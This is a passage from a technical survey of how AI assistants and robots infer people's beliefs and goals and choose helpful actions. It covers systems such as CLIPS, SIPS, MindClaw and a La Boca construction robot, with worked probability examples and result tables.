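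Longer reasoning doesn't reliably close such gaps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series and finds no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. On Hi-ToM, one of AutoToM's benchmarks, the non-reasoning models did better in most comparisons. Structure could therefore still help newer models on long stories, but results with GPT-4o don't establish how large the benefit would be.

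### Behaviour as a short program

AutoToM adds mental states until it can explain what someone did. By contrast, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, a paper from October 2025, introduces ROTE, a system that represents a person's behaviour as a short computer program in place of beliefs, desires and a planner. A language model writes several candidate programs, and ROTE gives more weight to those that fit the person's actions.

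Suppose Mary is looking for a glass in a row of kitchen cabinets. One candidate program might be "open the cabinets from left to right until you find a glass". This program might give the next cabinet in the row a probability of 0.90, while an inverse planner that treats five unopened cabinets as equally promising gives each one 0.20. If Mary opens that cabinet and then the next, the program has assigned her two moves a probability of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, about 16 times the planner's 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

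This approach suits habits and routines, which people often follow without weighing alternatives. It also takes very little computation, because it runs a short program instead of solving a planning problem for every possible goal. An inverse planner can represent a habit too, but only if its designers include a preference for going from left to right or a penalty for breaking the pattern.

The program is less useful when Mary's information changes. If someone tells her that the glasses are in the dishwasher, a model with a belief module can update its estimate of her belief and predict that she will go there. The program still predicts that she will open the next cabinet, unless it has a rule for what she does when told where to look. It also makes the same predictions whether she wants a glass or a bowl, so an assistant that relied only on her left-to-right routine could open the next door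 for her but couldn't determine what to fetch.

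## Choosing helpful actions from inferred goals

An assistant that has inferred what someone probably wants still has to decide how to help. If Mary is probably looking for a glass but might want a bowl, the assistant could fetch a glass, do something useful in either case, or ask her. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their instructions, then chooses among such options by comparing their expected costs.

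### Combining an instruction with actions

In one test, a person in a maze of locked rooms wants one of four gems and asks for a red key, but there are three, so the request alone is ambiguous. CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind, with actions for both themselves and the assistant, and that the request mentions part of it. The requested key is therefore probably one that the assistant would need to fetch in a plan to get a gem the person seems to be heading towards.

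The probability of each goal g is

P(g | actions, u) ∝ P(g) · P(u | plan for g) · Π P(a(t) | plan for g)

where u is the instruction and a(t) is the person's action at step t. The actor's planner supplies the action probabilities using the noisy-rational formula. For the instruction, CLIPS computes

P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | plan)

Here c is a command, a short formal summary of part of the plan. The program runs the plan forward, keeps only the kinds of action that its designers marked as worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and forms commands from up to three of these actions. A language model, whose prompt contains 18 commands paired with everyday sentences, then estimates how likely someone would be to express each command in the words the person used, without having to infer which gem the person wants.

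Suppose three gems are equally likely at first, and the person's steps have a probability of 0.45 if they want the yellow gem, 0.45 for the red and 0.10 for the blue. The instruction has a probability of 0.02 under the plans for yellow and blue, which need a red key from the assistant, and 0.002 under the plan for red, which doesn't. The steps alone leave yellow and red tied, and the words alone leave yellow and blue tied. Together they give yellow a probability of 0.76. (The probability of any exact sentence is tiny, but only the ratios matter.)

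CLIPS updates its probabilities only on what the person does and says, not on the assistant's own behaviour. If the assistant had been standing still and treated this as part of the joint plan, it would infer that the person wants a gem they can reach alone.

### Acting before the goal is certain

CLIPS doesn't pick the most probable goal and work towards it. For each action a that the assistant could take, it averages the cost over all the goals:

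expected cost(a) = Σ P(g) · C(g, a)

The assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected value of C(g, a), the cost of reaching goal g if the assistant takes action a now.

Suppose a person has goal A with probability 0.6 and goal B with probability 0.4, and would need 10 steps to reach either without help. Helping towards the wrong goal makes things worse, perhaps because it uses up a key. Asking a question takes 2 steps.

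| What the assistant does | Steps if the goal is A | Steps if the goal is B | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Helps towards A only | 4 | 14 | 8.0 |
| Helps towards B only | 14 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Helps a little towards both | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Asks, then helps towards the right goal | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

If the assistant can't ask which goal the person has, it should help towards both, although this saves only half as many steps as helping towards the right one. If p is the probability that the goal is A, helping towards A alone leaves an expected 14 − 10p steps, which is fewer than the 7 left by helping towards both only when p is above 0.7. The best choice also depends on how far a wrong guess sets the person back. If help towards A left the person 10 steps from B instead of 14, the expected number of steps at p = 0.6 would be 6.4, and helping towards A alone would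 be better.

Asking always takes 6 steps in total here, so it is the best choice until the probability of the more likely goal reaches 0.8. If the question itself took more than 3 steps, asking would never be the best choice. If the assistant misunderstood one answer in ten, the expected total for asking would rise to 7 steps, the same as for helping towards both goals.

CLIPS cannot ask questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to future work. Adding a question to its list of actions would not be enough, because CLIPS uses a standard shortcut called QMDP, which evaluates each action as if the assistant will know the goal once that action is done. Under this assumption, asking is no better than waiting for the same length of time. To ask at the right moment, the assistant's planning would have to account for what it might learn later.

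In one test, similar to the case in the table, a person asks the robot to unlock the red door, but there are two red doors. The person's goal is more likely to be the blue gem than the green one. Door 2 suits the quickest plan for the blue gem but would put the green one out of reach. Door 3 leads to both, so CLIPS unlocks it. The researchers also tested a method that draws one goal at random, according to its probability, and helps with that goal. This method unlocked Door 2 in 66% of cases. Across all the problems, its plans were longer than CLIPS's by 9% in the maze and 22% in a set of household tasks. It did better in the one maze problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, because it sometimes drew the right one by chance.

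### Results in a maze and a simulated home

CLIPS was tested on 30 maze problems and on 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that they want three of each.

The experiments compared CLIPS with versions that used only the instruction or only the person's actions. They also tested a literal listener, which used a language model to interpret the instruction without considering the person's goal. For the maze, the table shows results for the literal listener's more efficient version, which carried out the instruction in the quickest way. Precision is the share of a method's chosen keys or doors that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct keys or doors that it chose.

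| Method | Probability given to the true goal, maze | Precision, maze | Recall, maze | Plan length, maze | Plan length, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |

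Plan lengths are relative to CLIPS. With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions before the instruction contained little information about the goal by themselves. GPT-4V, an early model that accepts images, received only the last frame of each scene and sometimes named objects that weren't there. Its low score is weak evidence of how well newer models could do.

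The human figures come from 100 people who watched the maze scenes and judged what the person wanted and how the robot should help. CLIPS's outputs correlated at 0.93 with their average judgments of goals and at 0.96 with their average choices of help.

CLIPS's lead in plan length depends partly on the test procedure. In the main tests, every method stopped updating its probabilities after the instruction. When the assistants could keep watching the person, the version that used only actions produced plans in the maze that were 15% longer than those reported for CLIPS, down from 68% in the main tests. In the home, its plans were only 3% longer. The instruction therefore seems most useful early on, before the person's movements show where they are going.

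In these tests, CLIPS assisted a program instead of a real person. The program followed a joint plan towards the true goal, but switched to working alone once the assistant's behaviour was ten times more likely to be random than helpful. A real person may divide the work differently from the joint plan that CLIPS expects, or change their mind halfway through.

CLIPS also has to compute a plan for every goal on its list, which works for four gems but not for everything someone might want in a kitchen. Some newer systems avoid the list by having a language model infer the goal from the text. One of them, FISER, then has the model work out a feasible series of actions. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compared FISER with a system that adds generated stories and pictures to the same text. It tested both on 400 household episodes with ambiguous instructions, using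 four language models, the largest being GPT-5, and found no significant difference in any of 16 comparisons. Performance depended mainly on the language model and on how ambiguous the instruction was. The study did not include CLIPS, so it doesn't show whether explicit planning would have done better.

### A person who knows the whole map

CLIPS has no variable for the person's beliefs. Both players can see the entire maze at all times, so the actor's planner uses the true state of the world. CLIPS allows for some differences in preference. In the maze, it considers four possibilities for how much effort walking or unlocking a door takes each player. This lets it interpret a request from someone who would rather leave more of the work to the robot.

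Without a model of people's beliefs, CLIPS would misinterpret some requests in an ordinary building. Suppose someone wants the yellow gem and asks for a red key because they think a red door is in the way, but a colleague has already opened that door. Since the door is open, a plan for getting the yellow gem wouldn't include the key. CLIPS would therefore treat the request as evidence that the person wants a different gem, one that is behind a red door. The TrueBelief version of the food-truck model failed for the same reason.

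CLIPS also can't correct the mistake, because its assistant can fetch keys and open doors but can't communicate. Leonardo could at least point to the right box. To combine the two abilities, CLIPS would need a plan for each pairing of goal and belief. It already considers 16 combinations of gem and cost in the maze, and ten possible beliefs about the doors would raise this to 160. The expected-cost formula would keep its form but sum over both goals and beliefs, and saying "that door is open" would become one more action to compare.

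### Plans that stop partway

A person can know the whole map and still plan badly. In the actor model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed in 2020, the actor searches only part of the way to the goal, carries out that part of the plan, and then searches again. A random number sets how many positions the actor considers each time. With the main settings it averages about 38. The search itself is a noisy form of A*, which chooses the next position s to explore with probability

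P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

where f(s) is the usual A* score and γ sets the noise. The randomness therefore affects how the actor plans, whereas the usual noisy-rational formula adds it to each action.

This difference matters when a mistake can't be undone. In one example, an actor wants a blue gem behind two doors. They use their only key on the first door without first collecting the two more keys they needed, and can no longer reach the gem alone. An observer who assumes good planning would take this as evidence that the actor doesn't want the blue gem. The 2020 model infers that they do, because someone who looked only a few moves ahead might well have opened the first door to get closer to it. An assistant could then help by fetching another key.

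The observer's program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of hypotheses, each containing a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the actor reaches the end of it or departs from it. On a maze like the one used for CLIPS, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, against 154 seconds for a standard method that computed full policies. Three-quarters of the way through the actor's path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases. The standard method scored 33%, no better than chance, because its calculations didn't converge. A version of the standard method with advance access to the paths, which no live observer could have, reached 80%.

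In a pilot study, eight people inferred the actor's goal in ten of these scenes, six of which contained poor or failed plans. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the version that had seen the paths in advance. Five other people then moved through the maze themselves, and SIPS ranked their true goals first 79% of the time at the three-quarter point. These samples are small, but they suggest the model works for some human mistakes as well as simulated ones.

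CLIPS keeps step-by-step planning but largely drops the short-sighted actor. Its maze planner can search up to 262,144 positions at a time, a limit meant to save computing time rather than to represent a person's patience, and the model again places the noise in the person's actions. This change may make some inferences less accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute CLIPS's one wrong inference in the maze to inefficient moves by the person, but they did not test whether the 2020 actor model would have avoided it.

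### Getting people to reveal their goals

An assistant that is unsure of the goal can also change the situation so that the person's next action is more informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. They measure this by

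M(s) = Σ D(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where pᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next action in situation s if they have goal i, D is the distance between two sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over all pairs of goals.

For example, suppose a person and a robot have fetched most of the ingredients that a salad and a stew have in common. If the robot fetches the rest, the person has to start combining them. If someone making a salad puts the kale in the bowl 90% of the time, and someone making a stew puts it in the pan 90% of the time, seeing it go into the bowl raises the probability of a salad from 0.50 to 0.90. If the robot had left an ingredient on the shelf, the person might have fetched it, which would not have shown which dish they were making because both dishes use it.

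This can take fewer steps than asking a question, because the robot does useful work in the meantime. In the earlier table, doing a job that both goals need might delay the specific help by one step. If the person's next move then revealed the goal, the total would be 5 steps, compared with 6 for asking. Questions also have limits that a good action can avoid. Ghose and colleagues point out that "I want oatmeal for breakfast" leaves open whether to use milk or water and which toppings to add, and that asking about every detail is a burden.

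Their cooking robot looks up to four moves ahead. It favours jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and situations where the person's response should change its estimate of which recipe they are making. In simulations of 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this led to 0.70 extra steps. A robot that sought the most information, with too little regard for whether its actions helped, caused 7.02 extra steps. One that updated its probabilities and worked towards the most likely recipe caused 11.0.

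Both parts of the robot's objective contributed, though not quite as their roles suggest. The robot predicted the recipe well but wasted steps when it used only the preference for shared jobs. It wasted fewer steps with only the term meant to change its estimate, but predicted the recipe poorly. Taking the shared jobs may push the person into revealing actions, because it leaves them with the steps specific to one recipe.

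The researchers also built a seeker robot for hide-and-seek, where the hider does not want to reveal anything. The seeker drives the hider towards a place where several escape routes divide, then moves out of sight and watches which one the hider takes. With real robots, it caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, 24 fewer than a seeker that only tried to get closer.

These results don't yet show that the method succeeds with people who don't know how it works. The human's role was played by a program in the simulations and by one of the researchers in the trials with real robots, which included only two cooking sessions per method. The method assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goal, and that the robot has a list of the ways they might pursue each goal. A cook who puts the kale in the wrong container, or who waits for the robot to continue, would break these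 assumptions.

People also need to recognise what the robot is doing. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, a study of animation, includes a simulated robot that follows the best plan for helping another character. The robot's actions were consistent with both helping and indifference, so an inverse planner could not distinguish the two. The researchers then chose actions that would make the robot's attitude clear to an observer. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to identify the relationship between two characters from animations made this way. A household robot could use the same method to show that it is fetching a pan for someone, so that they don't get one themselves.

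### Evidence from human partners

An earlier user study, *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018), provides more direct evidence that people benefit from a robot that infers their goals. It reports gains both in measured performance and in how people perceived that performance. A robot might improve one without the other, for example by saving time while seeming unpredictable or intrusive to its partner. The results for the advised teams in ASIST were more mixed.

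To find out how much CLIPS's method adds, researchers could have people work with three versions of the same robot: one that acts on the most probable goal, one that minimises expected cost, and one that can also ask questions. The tasks would need to include some in which a wrong guess does real harm, because acting on the most probable goal is often good enough when wrong help does the person no harm.

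## Robots that combine language models with fixed rules

CLIPS uses a language model only to judge how someone might word a request, and a search program does the planning. Two systems from 2026 use language models much more broadly, to predict what a person will do and to plan the robot's actions, while fixed rules check the plans or help decide which part of the system runs next.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these, a robot arm that assembles a small structure with a person. The task is based on the game La Boca. The two partners place coloured pieces of different shapes in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Each has a picture of the finished structure from their own side and can't see the other's picture. They take turns and may talk, and they succeed only if the structure matches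 both pictures.

### Inferring the partner's picture

Both partners see every piece and every move, so the robot has no belief module for the person. It infers the person's intention, which is the picture g they are trying to build. The robot keeps a probability for each possible picture and updates it by Bayes' rule. This requires q(e | g), the probability that the person would do or say e if g were their picture. To save computation, the robot estimates q with two calls to a language model instead of running a planner for every picture. The first call receives the structure as the person sees it, one candidate picture and the history of the task, and predicts what the person might do. The second compares these predictions with what the person has done and rates how well they match. The robot uses this rating in place of q.

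Suppose there are four possible pictures, each with a probability of 0.25, and the person puts the red piece at the left edge. Only picture A has red there, so the first call predicts this move for A and other moves for the rest. If the second call rates the fit at 0.6 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, the probability of A rises to 0.50.

The second call uses all the person's moves so far, not just the latest. If the robot multiplies the old probabilities by each new rating, as Bayes' rule requires, it counts the early moves again at every update. Suppose the first moves make one picture twice as likely as each of the other three, and the later moves favour none of them. The first update raises that picture's probability to 0.40, where it should stay, but the second raises it to 0.57. The robot could become more confident without new evidence for that picture. Mangalindan and colleagues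 list better-calibrated probabilities as future work, along with having the robot ask a question when it is unsure.

The number of calls also grows with the number of pictures. Four pictures need eight calls per update, and 50 would need 100.

### Rejecting impossible moves

To plan its own turn, the robot uses a language model to choose an intermediate goal, such as finishing one corner, and then a move towards it. Language models often make mistakes about exact positions, so a Python program checks the move before the arm carries it out. The piece must still be available and fit inside the space without overlapping another piece. Every cell of the piece above ground level must have something directly beneath it.

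For example, the language model might propose placing a two-cell piece on top of a single block. The move passes the check if the piece stands upright, because the block supports the lower cell, which supports the upper one, but it fails if the piece lies flat, because one end has nothing under it. When a move fails, the program reports which rule it would break, and the language model revises the move, keeping the same intermediate goal where it can. When the person suggests a move aloud, the robot considers it using its own picture and its estimate of the person's. Any resulting move must pass the same check.

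The program checks only whether a move is possible, so it would accept one that ruins the person's picture. Avoiding such moves depends on the language model and the estimate of what the person wants.

### Three versions of the robot and five people

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot in random order. One used the complete design. Another had the same planner, conversation and checks but did not estimate the person's mental picture. The third used a policy that two programs had learned through reinforcement learning by practising with each other. Participants also rated their trust in the robot, and their average rating before they started was 68.6.

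| Version | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| No theory-of-mind part | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Four participants gave up on the reinforcement-learning version in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its 10.2 steps are not a completion time.

The complete version considered four pictures, three that participants could receive and one that nobody received. The probability it assigned to the correct picture started at 0.25 and, averaged across participants, rose after each update. But the robot updated its estimate only every second step, which allowed two updates per task. It learned nothing about the person's picture during the first two steps, which left only about three steps to use what it learned.

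Across the five participants, the two language-model versions differ by six steps in total, 26 against 32, and one person who had trouble with one version could account for the whole difference. Even if all five had needed fewer steps with the complete design, all five would favour the same version by chance one time in 16. Practice may also have helped one version more than another, because five people can't cover the six possible orders of three robots. The study shows that the design can work with real partners, and four people giving up on the same robot is hard to dismiss. The benefit of the theory-of-mind part remains a hypothesis, and Mangalindan and colleagues call the study a pilot.

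Simulations help explain why the reinforcement-learning version failed. In ten rounds of at most 15 steps, two reinforcement-learning programs finished every time, in an average of 5 steps. When one of them worked with a language-model planner, the pair never finished. The learned policy seems to work well with the partner it trained with and poorly with others. It could choose only legal moves, so following the construction rules wasn't enough to make it a good partner.

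Two language-model planners finished 60% of their rounds and averaged 12 steps. With a human partner, both language-model versions finished every round in about half as many steps, so the people may have done much of the coordinating.

A larger study could also give the version without theory of mind the list of four possible pictures, each with a fixed probability of 0.25. Any remaining difference would then come from the inference rather than from knowing the list.

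### From finished videos to live scenes

The construction robot takes turns with its partner, but a household robot has to decide for itself when to act. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that take in images and text can work out what help someone needs, using 590 scenes in two home simulators. (This is not the Zhang who worked on AutoToM.) In 390 scenes, someone has a false belief, usually about where an object is. In the other 200, someone has an unstated goal, as when a man in a wheelchair can't reach a cup.

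The model takes the whole video as input and then generates six layers of text: perception, belief, desire, intention, decision and action. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and walks around. The belief layer records both Alice's belief that the apple is on the table and its actual location in the refrigerator. The desire and intention layers describe the robot's own desire and intention to help Alice by handing her the apple. These two layers are therefore part of the robot's planner, although they have the same names as Alice's mental states.

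Models often guessed what a person wanted from the room instead of the person's behaviour. In a kitchen, a model might predict that someone wants to wash up when that person is looking for an object someone else has taken. GPT-4o got 2.91% of the actions right when it wrote all six layers, 0.82% when it went straight to the decision and action, and 0.90% when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The layers seem to help, but all three scores are very low.

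People scored only 26.26%, partly because the test compares their actions with a single reference answer. For Alice's apple, the reference is to walk to the refrigerator, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice. Someone who told her where it was would match at most one of these four actions. A small model the researchers trained on the scenes reached 15.40%. Some of that gain may come from learning which actions the simulators accept, since several untrained models scored zero after proposing actions such as "identify" or "scan".

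### The apple in the refrigerator

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) made this test live. The robot watches a scene as it unfolds and can step in at any time, and its actions change what happens next. It must also refrain from acting when nobody needs help. The researchers built a system called MindClaw for this task.

MindClaw keeps a table with separate entries for the facts the robot has observed and for what each person believes, much as Leonardo kept a second set of records for its partner. In one scene, David has a false belief about where an apple is. Supposing that he last saw it on the table, MindClaw could process the scene like this:

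| What happens | Where the apple is | Where David thinks it is | What MindClaw does |
|---|---|---|---|
| David sees the apple | Table | Table | Records the fact, then his belief |
| Someone moves it while he is out | Refrigerator | Table | Updates the fact |
| David returns and reads a book | Refrigerator | Table | Nothing |
| He goes to the table and starts searching | Refrigerator | No longer the table | Reasons about his situation, then acts |

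While David is reading, the table shows that he is wrong about the apple, but his mistake doesn't affect what he is doing, so the robot stays silent. Once he is searching, the reasoning module can conclude that his false belief is blocking him, and the robot brings him the apple from the refrigerator.

The last row shows a possible weakness in MindClaw's belief table, where each entry names a person, an object and a location. When David finds no apple on the kitchen table, he knows it isn't there but may not know where it is. BIP-ALM can represent this by removing one place from a list of possible locations, whereas MindClaw would need an entry such as "unknown".

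Waiting until a person is blocked can also waste their effort. If David is about to cross the house to fetch the apple, telling him at once would save him the trip. An assistant that minimised expected loss could weigh that trip against the interruption, but MindClaw's rule includes neither. The rule also doesn't easily cover someone who leaves the house with a tap running, since nothing stops them from leaving. MindPower includes scenes like this and treats turning off the tap as the person's unstated goal.

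### Choosing the next operation

A component called the Trigger chooses each of MindClaw's operations. It can add or change a fact, add or change someone's belief, start the reasoning module, start the action module, or do nothing. It also picks the person, object and location that the operation concerns from a list of valid options. With the Trigger, the system avoids running the more computationally demanding modules at every step. The Trigger also orders the operations so that the system updates its table before it reasons about a person, and reasons before it acts.

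To create the Trigger's rules, the researchers gave a language model pairs of correct and incorrect runs and had it summarise when each operation was appropriate. They then tested these conditions on all the runs and sorted them by strength. When MindClaw runs, a program looks for the strongest conditions first, mostly by matching patterns in the text or checking particular fields. If one holds and no other rule forbids the operation, MindClaw carries it out. In less clear cases, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, decides with the help of the weaker rules. GPT-5.5 describes the scene, reasons about the person and generates the robot's actions.

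These rules are less reliable than the ones that check the construction robot's moves. A program can determine exactly whether two pieces overlap, but a pattern that matches the word "searching" could miss a description of David rummaging through a drawer.

### How often MindClaw helped correctly

MindClaw scored 36.63% on precise intervention, which measures whether the robot steps in only when someone needs help. Its task accuracy, which measures whether it identified the right target and the relevant mental state, was 14.36%. According to Zhang and colleagues, models that went directly from images to actions scored at most 12.05% on precise intervention and 3.80% on task accuracy. However, one of the project's tables lists higher intervention scores for two of these models, 19.30% for VideoLLaMA3-7B and 15.60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which narrows MindClaw's lead.

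Every action MindClaw took satisfied the goal of helping. GPT-5.4 also scored 100% on this measure, despite its task accuracy of 3.80%, because the measure excludes cases where a system should have acted but didn't.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MindClaw's structure. MindClaw uses GPT-5.5, while the direct models include only the older GPT-5.4. MindClaw's Trigger also uses rules drawn from earlier runs, and the direct models don't have these rules. Running GPT-5.5 directly on the same scenes would make the comparison fairer.

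Zhang and colleagues tested the Trigger separately. The table shows how often different versions chose the correct operation, first over all steps and then only over steps where the correct choice was to do something.

| Trigger | All steps (%) | Steps that need an operation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.51 | 9.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.63 | 26.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.57 | 20.32 |
| Qwen3-4B with rules | 77.71 | 41.61 |
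| Qwen3-4B with training | 85.19 | 48.41 |
| Qwen3-4B with training and rules | 89.71 | 64.14 |

The second column is more informative, because a Trigger that never did anything would score at least 71% in the first column, more than GPT-5.5. This follows from the two scores in the last row, which are possible only if at least 71% of all steps need no operation. In the second column, the rules raise the small model's score by about 33 points without training and 16 points with it.

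Even the best version makes too many mistakes to handle scenes that require several correct choices. In the apple scene, MindClaw has to record a fact and a belief, update the fact, start the reasoning module and then start the action module. If each choice had a 64% chance of being right and the errors were independent, MindClaw would get all five right only about 11% of the time.

Removing the belief table reduced Qwen3-4B's score from 9.51% to 1.64%, but GPT-5.5's score fell only from 20.32% to 18.75%, perhaps because GPT-5.5 can infer more of what people know from its other inputs. The scores appear to measure the Trigger's choices on steps that need an operation, since GPT-5.5's 20.32% matches the table above. They don't measure how much the belief table improves the help people finally receive.

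All the people in these scenes are simulated. The simulators give MindClaw symbolic information about the scene as well as images, so its scores don't show how well it would work in a real home.

### When extra parts make a team worse

MindClaw's belief table helped the weaker language model more than the stronger one. But Kostka and Chudziak (2026) found in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that adding theory of mind doesn't always help weaker models. Their teams of three language-model agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, which lost health when supplies ran low. Each agent controlled one resource and had to coordinate its deliveries with the others.

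In some trials, each agent also wrote down what it expected the others to do, its own beliefs about the city, or both. A logic program checked the beliefs for contradictions and gave the agent up to three attempts to resolve them.

GPT-4o did well with or without these additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only predicted the other agents, and got worse when it also had to write down its beliefs. GPT-4o-mini's results varied. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models, improved with the additions, so they don't hurt every weaker model. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study included no tests of statistical significance, so these results are weak evidence about newer models.

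Kostka and Chudziak report that less capable models often made wrong predictions about the other agents and so coordinated poorly. Each agent wrote its predictions, beliefs and action in a single response, so an early mistake could affect the rest of the response. If the food agent wrongly expects the medicine agent to go to district 4, it may take food there too and leave another district short. The construction robot limits this problem by making its predictions in separate calls and keeping several hypotheses.

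An agent can also misjudge how much its partner is reasoning about it. If two agents approach a narrow doorway and each expects the other to go straight through, both will wait. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) examines this problem of matching partners' depth of reasoning.

The logic program can't correct such mistakes because it only checks whether an agent's beliefs are consistent. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to deliver medicine will pass if none of its other beliefs contradict this. The construction robot's program can check more because it compares each move with the actual positions of the pieces, but it has no such record of the person's intentions, so it can't check the language model's guess about which picture they have.

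## Which modules to learn and which to write by hand

The table shows how designers supplied each part of the main systems covered so far. "Absent" means the system lacks that part.

| System | Belief module | Desire module | Actor's planner | Inversion | Assistant's planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | Hand-coded | Absent | Hand-coded | Hand-coded | Hand-coded |
| Food-truck model | Hand-coded | Hand-coded | Hand-coded | Hand-coded | Absent |
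| ToMnet | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Absent |
| Search-and-rescue model | Hand-coded | Learned | Hand-coded | Learned | Absent |
| Standoff player | Hand-coded or learned | Absent | Hand-coded or learned | Absent | Hand-coded or learned |
| BDIBottleneck | Learned | Learned | Absent | Learned | Absent |
| BIP-ALM | Hand-coded | Absent | Language model | Hand-coded | Absent |
| AutoToM | Language model | Language model | Language model | Hand-coded | Absent |
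| CLIPS | Absent | Absent | Hand-coded | Hand-coded | Hand-coded |
| Construction robot | Absent | Absent | Language model | Hand-coded | Language model |
| MindClaw | Language model | Language model | Absent | Language model | Language model |

Some cells in the table are simplifications. ToMnet's networks match the columns only loosely. BDIBottleneck predicts a destination but not the steps towards it, so it has no planner in the sense used here. The construction robot applies Bayes' rule to ratings from a language model. The systems without a desire module start from a fixed set of possible goals.

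Designers have often hand-coded the belief module because people usually believe what they last saw, which is easy to write as a rule, and because data on what people believe is scarce. The networks that learned this module, in ToMnet, the Standoff player and BDIBottleneck, were all trained on simulated agents. Nobody can write a general rule for what people want, but there are plenty of records of what they choose. The search-and-rescue model's desire module is the only module in the table trained on recorded movements of real people.

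The best planner depends on the setting. In a maze or a damaged building, the map determines which steps make sense, and a search algorithm can find them. In a kitchen or a conversation, nobody can score every possible action, so newer systems often use a language model. Inverting the planner rarely requires training, because Bayes' rule is enough once the planner supplies probabilities. Training a network to imitate the result mainly saves computation.

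Only Leonardo, the Standoff player and MindClaw have both a belief module and a planner for their own actions, and none keeps a probability for each of several goals. The food-truck model and AutoToM weigh combinations of belief and desire but don't choose actions.

### One walk, three explanations

Someone walks past a café near their office and buys coffee at one further away. They may prefer the far café, or they may prefer the near one but believe it is closed. They may also have meant to stop at the near one but walked past it while reading a message, which is a failure of planning.

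An assistant should leave the first person alone, tell the second that the near café is open, and give the third a reminder. But the walk looks the same to an observer in all three cases. Doering and colleagues make the general point that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states.

Watching someone walk past a near café to a far one every day does little to show why they do it. They may prefer the far café, not know that the near one has reopened, or be following an old habit. If they look at an "open" sign on the near café and keep walking, a false belief becomes less likely. But they may still be acting out of habit, so the observer can't yet conclude that they prefer the far café.

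### Reversing the planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of a person's behaviour would not be enough to determine their preferences. They consider an observer who already knows the person's policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation, and who would therefore learn nothing new from watching further.

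A reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. Here the planner covers everything between what the person wants and what they do, including false beliefs, so it combines the belief module and the actor's planner. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

For any planner p, there is a reversed planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite:

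(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Reversing the reward as well gives

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose p plans rationally and R assigns a high value to the far café's coffee. The reversed pair then describes someone who hates that coffee and always chooses what they like least. Both people walk to the far café, so either pair predicts the walk. An assistant meant to help has to choose between the pairs, because it should fetch the coffee for the first person and keep it away from the second.

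A planner that ignores the reward and always returns π would also explain the behavior. It fits every possible reward function, so the person could want anything. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to an assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner. They show that whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes that policy's loss at least half the worst loss that any policy could cause.

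Scientists often prefer the simplest of competing explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two sign changes turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so the two pairs are about equally simple.

Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the true one. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be used to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The planner that ignores rewards comes close to this limit, since it needs only a little code besides π. A realistic planner also has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description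 of their planning would have to include the size of each such effect.

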